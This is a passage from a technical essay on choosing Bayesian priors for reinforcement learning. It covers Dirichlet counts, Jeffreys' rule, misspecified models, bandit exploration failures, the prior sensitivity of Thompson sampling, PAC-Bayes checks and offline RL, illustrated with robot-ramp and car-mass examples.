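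*Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) uses a similar example with 1,000 categories and only three observations, two in one category and one in another. With prior counts of 1/2, the two observed categories together get a probability of 0.008. Berger and colleagues object that this prior gives the 998 empty categories more importance than the two with data, and they consider counts of 1 even worse. They recommend counts of roughly 1/K, which give the two observed categories probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25.

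That recommendation suits systems in which only a few outcomes are common. If all 1,000 next states are equally probable, 100 transitions will reach about 95 of them, and the other 905 will have a combined true probability of about 90 percent. Prior counts of 1 give those unseen states a combined 82 percent, while prior counts of 1/1,000 give them less than 1 percent.

*Superiority of Bayes estimators over the MLE in high dimensional multinomial models* (2019) compares estimates from two priors with the observed frequencies. With five outcomes and five observations, adding a prior count of 1 to each outcome reduces the average error by 50 percent, and adding 1/5 reduces it by 28 percent. But adding 1/5 improves on the frequencies for 99.8 percent of all possible distributions by volume, compared with 94.4 percent for adding 1. The average error is taken over a uniform distribution, which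 favours the uniform prior (counts of 1).

The prediction also depends on how many outcomes the designer lists. With a prior count of 1/2 for each outcome, the predictive probability of a transition that has occurred 100 times out of 100 is 96 percent if the designer lists ten possible next states, but 17 percent if the designer lists 1,000. *Covariant priors and model uncertainty* (2015) describes this as a paradox, because a modeller can always add more outcomes that never occur, and the estimated frequencies of the others tend to zero as the list grows.

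A prior can also be flat over states but highly informative about their features, as *Marginally Specified Priors for Nonparametric Bayesian Estimation* (2012) points out for tables of counts. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe a robot's state, one of which is whether the floor is wet. There are 1,024 states, and a starting count of 1 for each implies a Beta(512, 512) prior for the probability that the floor is wet after a given action. Before seeing any data, the agent is therefore 95 percent sure that this probability is between 0.47 and 0.53. If the floor is wet after each of the first 100 transitions, the predictive probability rises only to 0.54.

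These differences affect reinforcement learning in practice. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013) use a sparse prior in *Model based Bayesian Exploration* because they expect most actions to lead to only a few states. This prior reserves some probability for new next states and divides the rest among those already observed. Guez and colleagues used the same kind of prior for the grids and the maze on which they tested BAMCP. For the Double-loop, which is deterministic, they used prior counts equal to one divided by the number of states. Their results therefore come from priors that suited the problems.

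### Known symmetry and missing information

Equal probabilities are easier to defend when they describe a known symmetry. Suppose a factory has 101 cars, weighing 950, 951 and so on up to 1,050 kg, and the engineers pick one by lot. They know that each mass is equally probable. Applying indifference to 1/mass instead would be a mistake, because the lottery gives each car the same chance of being picked. Engineers who have only a manual with a range in it might write down the same uniform distribution without knowing that the masses are equally probable.

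Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances of events and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge". As the earlier example of two coins showed, a distribution over the bias can distinguish a fair coin from one of unknown bias, even though a single predictive probability cannot. (In Ellsberg's well-known choice problems, many people also treat the two cases differently.)

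But Fisher's point then applies to the distribution over the bias. A machine might produce coins whose biases are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and someone who knew this would have the same uniform prior as someone who knew nothing about the coin. Adding a distribution over priors moves the problem up another level. A prior can therefore distinguish randomness from uncertainty about a parameter, but one cannot tell from its shape whether it came from evidence or from a default rule.

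### Assumptions that nobody knows to be true

The third premise is the most doubtful. Taken strictly, it would rule out much more than priors. The engineers do not *know* that their scale's errors are normally distributed, and the robot's operator does not know that each attempt at the ramp has the same probability of success. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) apply the objection to the use of a single arbitrary likelihood as well as a single arbitrary prior. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that learning always needs assumptions, and that without them it is hard to draw any useful conclusion from data.

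A more defensible premise is that an assumption needs support in proportion to how much depends on it. Under this premise, a uniform prior over the narrow range of masses is acceptable for predicting the car's average speed, even though nothing favors it over other priors, while a uniform prior over the wide range needs further evidence. The original argument treats the two cases alike because its only test is whether the distribution follows from the range, and a distribution never follows from a range alone.

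### Priors as statements of belief

Subjective Bayesians reject the third premise in any form. They hold that a prior describes what someone believes and does not have to follow from the evidence. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give the example of a particular horse winning a particular race, where degrees of belief make sense but it is unnatural to imagine many repetitions of the race. Similarly, a prior over the mass of one car does not imply that the mass varies.

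Sosa and colleagues summarise five axioms of rational preference that support this view. For example, preferences must be transitive, and new information must not reverse a preference between two certain outcomes. Anyone who satisfies all five must have degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability, revise them by Bayes' rule, and choose the action with the highest expected utility.

The last axiom requires a person to judge every uncertain event exactly as likely as some standard event, such as drawing one of the first *k* balls from an urn of 1,000 numbered balls. The engineers must then name a *k* that makes them indifferent between winning a prize if one of those balls is drawn and winning it if the car weighs less than 1,000 kg. If they know only that the mass is between 100 and 10,000 kg, they may find no such *k*. They might be unable to rank the bet on the car against a bet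 on either 300 or 700 balls. The axioms show the form that precise, consistent beliefs must take, but they assume a precision that people with little information may lack.

The axioms also do not favour any particular prior. One engineer may assign a 9 percent probability to the car weighing less than 1,000 kg and another may assign 91 percent, and both can satisfy every axiom. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes the point that Bayes optimality does not depend on how well beliefs match reality. This answers the objection that choosing a prior means claiming knowledge nobody has, but someone who has to certify the car as safe will want more than consistent beliefs.

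### Jeffreys' rule

Objective Bayesians look for rules that give everyone with the same model the same prior. The best known is by Harold Jeffreys. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) credits Jeffreys' book with the general principle of deriving such priors from the distribution of the data. The rule is

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ), with I(θ) = E[(d log p(D | θ)/dθ)²]

I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of the data responds to a small change in the parameter. Replacing θ with another parameter φ multiplies the Fisher information by (dθ/dφ)². Its square root is therefore multiplied by |dθ/dφ|, just as any probability density is. Engineers who work with mass and engineers who work with 1/mass thus arrive at the same beliefs. *Deterministic Objective Bayesian Analysis for Spatial Models* (2023) explains that Jeffreys developed the rule because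 the constant prior lacks this property.

For the ramp, the rule gives Beta(1/2, 1/2), so 8 successes in 10 attempts lead to a predictive probability of 0.77 instead of 0.75. For the car, the rule gives no answer until the engineers specify how they will measure the mass. Take the wide range again:

- If they use a scale whose errors have the same spread at every mass, the Fisher information is constant. The prior is uniform over mass, and the chance of under 1,000 kg is 9 percent.
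- If the scale's errors are a fixed percentage of the mass, the prior is uniform over the logarithm of the mass, and the chance is 50 percent.
- If they apply a known force and measure the acceleration with errors of constant spread, the prior is uniform over 1/mass, and the chance is 91 percent.

All three rows of the earlier table reappear, although the car is the same and nobody has measured anything yet. Jeffreys' rule stops the prior from depending on the choice of parameter but makes it depend on the planned experiment.

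Jeffreys' prior can even depend on how the experimenter decides when to stop. If the robot makes exactly ten attempts and succeeds eight times, the predictive probability of success is 0.77. If it instead continues until it has made eight successful deliveries, and fails twice along the way, the prior is different and the predictive probability is 0.76. The same outcomes therefore lead to slightly different predictions. *Default Bayesian Analysis for the Multivariate Ewens Distribution* (2012) reports a related problem in a model of how samples divide into groups. Jeffreys' prior there depends on the sample size, so analysing the data in batches gives different results from analysing them all at once.

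Berger and colleagues regard Jeffreys' rule as the best objective choice, from many perspectives, for regular models with one parameter, but they know of no example with several parameters in which they would recommend it. In one of their examples, many unknown quantities are each measured once with a standard error of 1. The rule gives a constant prior, which is sensible for each quantity separately, but the posterior for the average of their squares concentrates around the true value plus 2. If all the quantities are zero, the agent becomes nearly certain that this average is close to 2. This is a concern for MDPs because the return of a policy depends on many transition probabilities.

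Replacing the constant prior with a very wide but proper one, meaning one whose total probability is finite, does not solve the problem. In the same example, a normal prior with a variance of 1,000 gives almost the same wrong answer. Berger and colleagues consider such priors more dangerous in some cases, because they can hide that the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of width. The answer in the ramp example similarly depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Under a uniform prior, the average time of a robot that always tries the ramp is infinite. It is 6.9 minutes if the operator excludes values of θ below 0.001, and 13.8 minutes if the operator excludes only those below 0.000001.

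Objective Bayesians make some of these concessions. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) finds that some guidance in choosing the prior seems unavoidable when categories greatly outnumber observations. *Rejoinder* (2009), a reply to critics of the 2008 paper on Jeffreys, accepts that no single noninformative prior can satisfy everyone unless statisticians formally agree to use Jeffreys' as a default. It compares such a default to the Black–Scholes formula, which financial analysts use as common ground without believing that it describes real prices. Such a convention makes results reproducible, but ignorance of the mass still gives no reason to prefer one set of probabilities.

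### Priors from earlier tasks

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe the ability to use prior knowledge as one of the main attractions of Bayesian reinforcement learning. Earlier tasks are an obvious source of such knowledge. Suppose the operator has used the robot in many similar buildings, and the success probabilities of their ramps had a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A Beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has counts of about 5.8 and 2.5. With this prior, the predictive probability of success on a new ramp starts at 0.70, and the prior carries about as much weight as eight attempts.

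This prior describes frequencies the operator has observed, so it avoids the problem of choosing a parameter. Expressing the same records as average times instead of success probabilities would not change what they imply. The operator must still assume that the new ramp resembles a random draw from the earlier ones. That assumption fails if, for example, the new customer bought the robot because the building's ramp is unusually steep. Badings and colleagues could accept this reply in full, because their argument assumes that the operator lacks such records.

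An agent with no earlier tasks to learn from can estimate part of the prior from the current task. Empirical Bayes methods choose the starting count that makes the observed data most probable. In Berger and colleagues' example with three observations, this count is about 1.4/1,000 per category. After 100 identical transitions, however, the best-fitting count is zero, and the agent would consider every other next state impossible. Wang and Polson point out that such methods give a single estimate of the count and no measure of its uncertainty.

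A hierarchical prior keeps that uncertainty by putting a distribution on the count. Suppose the agent considers counts of 1, 1/2 and 1/1,000 equally probable. The first transition does not favour any of them. If the second transition leads to the same state, the probability of 1/1,000 rises from 33 to 99 percent, because a repeat is very unlikely under the other two counts. If it leads elsewhere, that probability falls to 20 percent. The agent therefore learns quickly whether the next states are concentrated, and after 100 identical transitions it is almost certain that they are.

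This largely solves the practical problem in the example with 1,000 next states, but someone still has to choose the three candidates and their equal weights. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that hierarchical models inherit the difficulties of uniform priors, and Caprio and colleagues consider sets of priors easier to justify philosophically. *Learning is planning* (2012) points out that most Bayesian reinforcement learning algorithms that used any prior used only a flat Dirichlet prior, which does not generalise from one state to another.

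### When data outweigh the choice

Often the engineers can weigh the car, and one reading can almost eliminate a disagreement that no argument about indifference could settle. Suppose the scale from the earlier example, with its standard deviation of 20 kg, again reads 1,010 kg. For the wide range, the probability that the car weighs less than 1,000 kg was 9 percent under the uniform prior over mass and 91 percent under the uniform prior over 1/mass. After the reading, the probabilities are 31 and 32 percent.

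This works because both priors are nearly flat over the few dozen kilograms that the reading leaves plausible. A prior concentrated around 960 kg would still give a different answer. The data must also be informative enough, and 100 observations were too few in the example with 1,000 next states. With a starting count of 1, the agent would need 98,900 identical transitions to make the prediction it would make after 99 with a starting count of 1/1,000. An agent also has to act before the data arrive, and its prior may lead it to avoid the actions that would supply them.

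### The case for "epistemic AI"

*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, a position paper by Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), extends the case against priors to machine learning in general. It argues that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance, because Bayesian methods must distribute a fixed amount of belief even where knowledge is lacking. It recommends "second-order" measures such as sets of probability distributions. Manchingal and colleagues want to generalise Bayesian methods rather than abandon them.

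Some of their criticisms are right. Default priors can be improper, for instance, and Jeffreys' rule can violate the likelihood principle, which requires inferences to depend on the data only through the likelihood function, as the two ways of counting eight successes and two failures showed. But they wrongly claim that Jeffreys' prior is not invariant under a change of parameter. They also cite the Bernstein–von Mises theorem when warning that a badly chosen prior can bias learning for a long time. The theorem in fact gives conditions under which the prior's influence eventually disappears, though not necessarily soon.

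Some critics object that Bayesian inference represents uncertainty by a single posterior instead of explicitly measuring the lack of knowledge. Their main example is a pack of cards. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a complete standard pack is 1/52, but an unknown pack might have missing cards, duplicates or jokers. A Bayesian can answer that a posterior over possible packs does distinguish the two cases. If someone draws the ace of spades, returns it and shuffles, the chance of drawing it again from the standard pack is still 1/52, or 1.9 percent. For an unknown pack with a starting count of 1 for each of the 52 cards, it rises to 2/53, or 3.8 percent. To allow for jokers, the Bayesian must add them to the list of outcomes and decide how probable they are.

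Manchingal and colleagues also say that Bayesian posteriors can look similar whether they reflect no knowledge or weak evidence. This is true in one sense. Someone who starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees four heads in eight tosses has the posterior Beta(5, 5). Someone who has never seen the coin tossed might choose the same distribution as a prior. The two will make identical predictions from then on, though only the first has evidence from tosses. The distribution does not contain the data, but a Bayesian can keep a separate record of it.

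The paper supports its case with experiments on image classification. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, four models that use second-order measures were better than two approximate Bayesian methods and two ensembles at combining accuracy with well-calibrated confidence and at recognising pictures unlike those in training. These results are a reason to use such models for similar tasks, but the experiments compare practical approximations for large neural networks. They do not test exact Bayesian inference about a mass or a success probability, where the choice of prior is easy to examine directly.

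This examination is also the most practical Bayesian answer to the original argument. The engineers can calculate the best controller under each of the three uniform priors for the car's mass. If all three priors give the same controller, the engineers do not need to decide which prior is right. Otherwise, their information is not enough to determine which controller is best. Berger and colleagues warn that this kind of sensitivity analysis can be difficult when a complex problem has several priors or many parameters.

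## What happens when the prior or the model class is wrong

Comparing controllers under several priors is a useful check only if at least one of the priors is reasonable, and all of them may share a mistake. If they all give the true system a very low probability, Bayes' rule can raise it when the data favour that system strongly enough, but if they give it a probability of zero, it stays at zero whatever the data.

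In the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) considers a wrong model a bigger problem than a wrong prior. In models with finitely many parameters, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not fix a wrong model. This comparison takes the data as given, but an agent that chooses its own actions may never collect the data that would correct its prior.

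### A good arm that the agent never tries

The agent again chooses between a sure payment of 0.55 and an arm that pays 1 with unknown probability θ. This time its prior is Beta(1, 9), which is what a uniform prior becomes after eight failures in a row. The prior mean is 0.1, but the true value of θ is 0.9.

By the agent's own reckoning, the first pull of the unknown arm costs 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. At best, that pull would reveal θ exactly, and the agent could take the better arm from then on. The average gain per later pull would be the average amount by which θ exceeds 0.55, counting zero when it does not. The prior probability that θ exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)⁹, so this gain is

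∫ (1 − *x*)⁹ d*x* from 0.55 to 1 = 0.45¹⁰/10 ≈ 0.000034

The agent would need about 13,200 later pulls to make up for the reward it gives up on the first. At any horizon below about 13,000 pulls, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries the better arm. The true threshold is higher, because one pull does not reveal θ. Waiting does not help, because the agent learns nothing about the better arm from pulling the sure one. Over 13,000 pulls, the agent loses 0.35 × 13,000 = 4,550 compared with always pulling the better arm.

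Very little evidence would correct this prior. At a success rate of 0.9, 13 pulls are enough to raise the predictive probability above 0.55. The agent does not make these pulls because it expects to lose by making them.

By the same calculation, an agent with any discount factor below 0.9999 would never try the arm. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that discounting is essential to the classic results in which an agent following Gittins indices may never find the better arm. Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding rule without discounting learns completely, but that is little help to an agent with only 1,000 pulls.

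Posterior sampling does better here because it does not weigh losses against gains. It draws a θ above 0.55 with probability 0.45⁹, or about once in 1,300 pulls, so it eventually tries the arm.

### A grain of truth is not enough

A prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives the true system a positive probability. (For a continuous parameter, the prior must instead give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true value, as Beta(1, 9) does.) The condition is hard to meet when the environment contains other learning agents, because each agent's prior must cover policies that the others derive from their own priors. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed a class of policies large enough to meet it.

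*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if its prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment positive probability. But this convergence covers only the outcomes of actions the agent actually takes. Suppose the prior gives 90 percent probability to a machine that stops all payments forever after one pull of the unknown arm, and 10 percent to the truth, which is that the arm is harmless and pays 0.9 on average. Pulling the unknown arm is then worth at most 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per pull, compared with 0.55 for the sure arm, however long the horizon. The agent therefore keeps pulling the sure arm, which pays the same under both hypotheses, so the 90 percent never changes.

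Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a general version of this result for AIXI, an idealised agent whose prior gives positive probability to every computable environment. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI follows that policy as long as the reward it expects from doing so exceeds a small threshold. Under this prior, any deviation from the policy very probably leads to zero reward for ever.

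Leike and Hutter suggest extra exploration or optimism as remedies. Leike and colleagues show that agents based on posterior sampling converge to nearly optimal play in unknown computable environments with other agents. In the example, such an agent would draw the harmless hypothesis one time in ten and soon discover the truth, but if the trap were real, the agent would soon fall into it.

### The closest wrong model

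Now suppose the robot's operator considers only two success rates for the ramp, 0.3 and 0.6, and gives them equal probability. The true rate is 0.5, and 50 of the first 100 attempts succeed. The likelihood ratio between the two candidates is

(0.6/0.3)⁵⁰ × (0.4/0.7)⁵⁰ ≈ 790

The posterior odds in favour of 0.6 are therefore about 790 to 1. The posterior standard deviation, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty about θ, has fallen from 0.15 to 0.01. After 500 successes in 1,000 attempts, the odds are about 10²⁹ to 1 and the standard deviation is practically zero, but the estimate is still wrong by 0.1. An agent with these beliefs about a bandit arm would prefer it to a sure payment of 0.55 and lose an average of 0.05 per pull indefinitely, because further pulls would tend to make it more certain of 0.6.

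Jewson gives the general rule that, under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is how much higher the log-probability of an observation is, on average, under the truth than under the candidate. Here it is 0.020 for 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3. The difference adds up with every attempt, so the odds favoring 0.6 over 0.3 grow exponentially.

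*Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (2025), a position paper, recommends treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty only as lower bounds, because they leave out the error of the model itself. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that calibrated estimates can be trustworthy locally, but also proves that the spread of a calibrated model's predictions cannot encode its bias. The two papers thus agree that model error has to be checked separately.

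In the ramp example, the operator can easily see that θ = 0.6 is wrong by comparing it with the data instead of with 0.3. If θ were 0.6, the probability of 50 or fewer successes in 100 attempts would be about 3 percent, and that of 500 or fewer in 1,000 would be less than one in a billion. Bayes' rule does not include this check, because it only divides probability among the listed candidates.

### Missing states, impossible transitions and drift

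An MDP model often excludes the true system because it is missing a state. Suppose the ramp is dry for half of all deliveries, with θ = 0.8, and wet for the other half, with θ = 0.2. The robot's model has only one θ, and what the robot learns about θ depends on its policy. If it tries the ramp once per delivery and then takes the detour, half its attempts succeed. It concludes that retrying the ramp until it succeeds would take two minutes on average, and starts doing so.

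The robot now averages five attempts per delivery on a wet ramp and 1.25 on a dry one, so its success rate per attempt falls to 2/6.25 = 0.32. As these data accumulate, the estimate drops below 1/3 and the robot switches permanently to the detour, which takes three minutes per delivery. Trying the ramp once and taking the detour only if that fails would average 2.5 minutes, but no single value of θ makes that the best policy.

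Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, study where such loops end. In their "Berk–Nash equilibrium", the agent's policy is optimal under its belief, and the belief holds only the candidates closest to the true transition probabilities. This measure of closeness gives more weight to the states and actions that the policy visits often. In one example, a job seeker who does not realise that layoffs are more common when jobs are scarce becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low. In another, an investor who overlooks a positive correlation between shocks to productivity and to the investor's own preferences underestimates productivity and invests too little.

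A missing state can also make the posterior too narrow. Suppose the robot makes ten attempts a day for ten days, and the ramp stays either wet or dry all day. The model treats the 100 attempts as independent, which gives a posterior standard deviation of about 0.05. But the observed success rate depends on the weather of only ten days, so its standard deviation across ten-day periods is about 0.10. A 95 percent credible interval then contains the long-run average only about two times in three.

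Jewson describes a common remedy, the tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power *w*, with *w* below 1 giving the data less weight. Here a *w* of about 1/4 would give the posterior roughly the right width. Tempering would not help the operator who considers only 0.3 and 0.6, because even with *w* = 1/4, the posterior odds in favour of 0.6 are more than ten million to one after 1,000 attempts.

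A transition that the model treats as impossible causes a different problem. If the robot falls off the ramp into a state that is not on the list, every candidate gives this event probability zero. The posterior is then undefined because the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) allow any distribution as the posterior in such cases and mention the prior as a default. The designer can at least notice this error, whereas a posterior of 790 to 1 looks normal.

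Drifting dynamics are harder to notice. Suppose the ramp has a θ of 0.8 for the first 100 attempts and then wears smooth, so that θ falls to 0.2. An agent that started from a uniform prior and saw 80 successes before the change needs about 350 more attempts before its estimate drops below 1/3 and it switches to the detour. If it had seen only 8 successes in 10 attempts before the change, it would need about 38. The more data the agent has from before the change, the more slowly it adapts. When the first agent switches, its posterior mean is 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.02, though the ramp's true success rate was 0.8 before the change and 0.2 after it.

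### When the agent's choices produce the evidence

Posterior sampling recovers from a prior that is merely pessimistic, but it may not recover from a wrong model class. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study an agent that uses posterior sampling with two actions and two candidate models, both of which may be wrong. One of their examples is a firm choosing between a high and a low price. The table gives two versions of this problem with made-up figures for average revenue. Actual revenue has a variance of 1 around the true average.

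| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5 | 6 |
| First firm, model A | 5 | 4 |
| First firm, model B | 3 | 6 |
| Second firm, model A | 7 | 6 |
| Second firm, model B | 5 | 8 |

In both versions, the high price is optimal under model A and the low price is optimal under model B. For the first firm, each model correctly predicts sales at the price that is optimal under it. Sales at the high price therefore support A and sales at the low price support B, so the firm eventually settles on one model, depending on the prior and early luck. If it settles on A, it loses 1 per period forever. Dai and colleagues call this regime "self-confirming".

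For the second firm, each model is accurate at the price the firm would not charge if it believed that model. When the firm charges the high price, the data favour B, which leads it to switch to the low price. The data then favour A, which leads it back to the high price. In this "self-defeating" regime, the posterior never settles, even with unlimited data. Because the evidence is equally strong in both directions, the firm charges each price half the time in the long run and loses 0.5 per period on average.

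If the two models recommend different actions and one model is closer to the truth under both actions, the posterior converges to that model. This is good for the agent only if that model also recommends the better action. For larger sets of models, Dai and colleagues show, under a mild symmetry assumption, that the agent becomes less likely to oscillate among all the models as their number grows, and more often settles on one or a few.

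### How much reward a wrong prior costs

The regret bound for posterior sampling that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues quote assumes that the prior is right. With the Beta(1, 9) prior and 1,000 pulls, the bound is 2.5. But if θ is 0.9, a posterior-sampling agent has a 47 percent chance of never trying the better arm in 1,000 pulls, in which case its regret is 350.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, therefore bound the regret for the true system itself. They consider two actions and two candidate models, one of which is true and has prior probability *p*. Up to factors that do not depend on *p* or *T*, the regret after *T* steps is at most

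√(*T*/*p*) for small *p*, and √((1 − *p*)*T*) for *p* close to 1

They also construct problems in which the regret is this large, up to a constant factor. If *p* falls from 1/2 to 1/200, the first bound becomes ten times as large. In the problem they use for small *p*, only one arm gives information about which model is true, and only the true model recommends pulling it. An agent that gives the true model a low probability therefore rarely pulls that arm and rarely sees evidence for the model.

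The proof uses a property of Bayes' rule. If the true system is among the candidates and *p* is the probability assigned to it, the expected value of 1/*p* does not change from one step to the next. Suppose the ramp's success probability is either 0.5 or 0.2, with equal prior probability, and 0.5 is true. Then 1/*p* starts at 2. It falls to 1.4 after a success and rises to 2.6 after a failure, and these are equally likely, so the average is still 2. This means the true model rarely loses nearly all its probability. If that probability starts at 1/2, the chance that it ever falls to 1 percent is at most 2 percent.

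The dependence on *p* is not specific to Bayesian methods. Liu and Li report that EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm that starts with a weight for each model, has the same worst-case dependence on the true model's weight, up to logarithmic factors.

Other results on prior sensitivity are mixed. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) reports that under the worst combination of prior and environment, the regret per period may never vanish. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) tested normal, *t*, exponential and beta priors and found that regret grew at the same long-run rate under all four, though it varied more early on under some. The shape of a prior may matter little if the agent still explores enough, but a prior that stops it from exploring can severely hurt performance.

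Convergence in the long run is little help to a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a reader leaves. Simchowitz and colleagues study such short tasks. They assume that nature draws each task from a true prior while the agent uses a wrong one. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the wrong prior changes the expected total reward of posterior sampling over *H* steps by at most

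2*H*²ε

The bound grows with the square of *H* because each step adds at most 2ε to the probability that the agent's run differs from the one it would have had with the right prior. Over *H* steps, that probability is at most 2*H*ε, and a run that differs can lose up to *H*, which gives a bound of 2*H*²ε. With ε = 0.01 and ten steps, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the bound, so the square is unavoidable in the worst case.

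An exact Bayes-optimal agent has a better guarantee. Changing the prior changes the expected total reward of any fixed plan by at most *H*ε, so the agent loses at most 2*H*ε by choosing the best plan under the wrong prior. In the same example, it loses at most 0.2.

All these guarantees require a small ε. Between the uniform prior and Beta(1, 9), ε is 0.68, and the bound exceeds the largest possible reward even for a single step. The guarantees also apply only to averages over many tasks. For one ramp with a fixed θ, the "true prior" puts all its probability on a single value, so its distance from any continuous prior is 1.

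Simchowitz and colleagues found in experiments that an agent can do better by learning the prior from earlier tasks. In one experiment, six arms form two groups with strongly correlated rewards, and each task lasts ten steps. Posterior sampling with a learned prior quickly overtook the same method with a fixed wrong prior. When the agent learned only the average rewards, it still performed well below posterior sampling with the true prior. Learning the correlations too brought it close to that level, after up to 5,000 tasks of exploration.

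In another experiment, four of the 20 arms reveal which task the agent faces but never give much reward. Posterior sampling never pulls them, even with the true prior, because none of them is the best arm in any task. A method that looks one step ahead does pull them, and with the true prior it collected much more reward than any version of posterior sampling.

### Checking a prior against data

PAC-Bayes methods give guarantees that hold whether or not the prior is right. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) describes the "prior" as a distribution over hypotheses that is largely or completely independent of the data. The "posterior" is any distribution the learner selects after seeing the data, not necessarily by Bayes' rule. The bound on the posterior's error has a term for how badly the posterior fits the data and a penalty for how far it is from the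 prior, which shrinks with more data.

Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári (2012), in *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, use such a bound to decide how far to trust a prior. In their experiment, a car with a weak engine must get up a mountain. They learned the value function of a policy in the original problem and used it as the prior mean in two new problems, one where acceleration has twice its original effect and one where the rewards are very different. A weight λ determines how much the prior counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the ordinary Bayesian posterior), and the method picks the λ with the lowest bound. The table gives the average squared error of the estimated values.

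| Method | Similar problem | Different rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Data only (λ = 0) | 2.35 | 0.03 |
| Bayesian (λ = 1) | 1.03 | 2.38 |
| PAC-Bayes | 1.03 | 0.07 |
| λ chosen by PAC-Bayes | 1 | 0.06 |

The method gave the prior full weight in the problem where it helped and almost no weight in the second problem, where it misled. The ordinary posterior made no such adjustment, and its error in the second problem was about 80 times that of an estimate from the data alone.

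The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that PAC-Bayes bounds are typically looser than standard bounds when the standard assumptions hold. A prior far from every good policy can make the bound useless even with abundant data. The check also requires relevant data. It could show that the operator's belief in 0.6 is wrong, but it could not do the same for the agent's Beta(1, 9) prior, because the agent has no data on the arm it avoids.

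### Fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset that someone else collected, so it faces the problem of the untried arm on a larger scale. Under independent priors, even a million pulls of one arm leave the prior for the other unchanged, as with the second ramp the robot never tried.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the Bayesian approach to such data. The agent computes a posterior over the dynamics from the dataset, then finds a policy by solving a Bayes-adaptive problem with that posterior as the prior. In practice, the posterior is usually an ensemble. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026), for example, trains 100 neural networks on the dataset and weights them equally at the start, because designers often have too little information to choose more specific weights.

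The usual alternative to the Bayesian approach is conservatism, which penalises actions outside the dataset or plans for nearly the worst model that fits the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a two-armed bandit whose dataset covers only one arm. The observed arm gives an average reward of 0.5, and with a large enough penalty, the conservative agent always chooses it. The Bayesian agent briefly tries the unseen arm at first, so it loses a little reward if that arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

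This result depends on the prior for the unseen arm. Ni and colleagues' ensemble members disagreed widely about it, so the agent had a reason to explore. With a Beta(1, 9) prior and the 100 pulls of their test, trying the arm would lose 0.4 in reward on average and gain at most 0.01 on average from later pulls, so the Bayesian agent would behave exactly like the conservative one. The dataset contains nothing about the unseen arm, so how widely the ensemble members disagree about it reflects only how the networks were built and trained.

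Their full algorithm, NEUBAY, uses 100 networks and a policy with memory, and trains the policy on imagined runs that often last hundreds of steps. It stops a run when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. NEUBAY achieved the best average score to date on seven of 33 standard datasets for simulated robots, and three of these gains were statistically significant. The next table shows how often it was among the best methods.

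| Kind of dataset | Number of datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY did worst where the data cover few alternatives, which is also where the posterior depends most on the prior. In a group of maze tasks, its average score was 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best conservative method that also learns a model. Adding a penalty for uncertainty did not help on average but made a large difference on some datasets, raising the score from 54 to 106 on one for a hopping robot. The penalty made the maze results even worse, so a lack of caution does not explain every failure. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by performance in the true environment, a common practice that is impossible for someone who has only the dataset.

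In the position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training should preserve an agent's ability to explore and correct itself later. They distinguish gaps in the dataset from changes in the system after data collection. After such a change, the posterior can be confidently wrong even about actions that the dataset covers well. They accept that some conservatism may still be necessary, and they describe how to specify the prior as an open problem. One suggestion is to take the prior from a large model pretrained on the dynamics of many systems.

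### The reply that every learner needs assumptions

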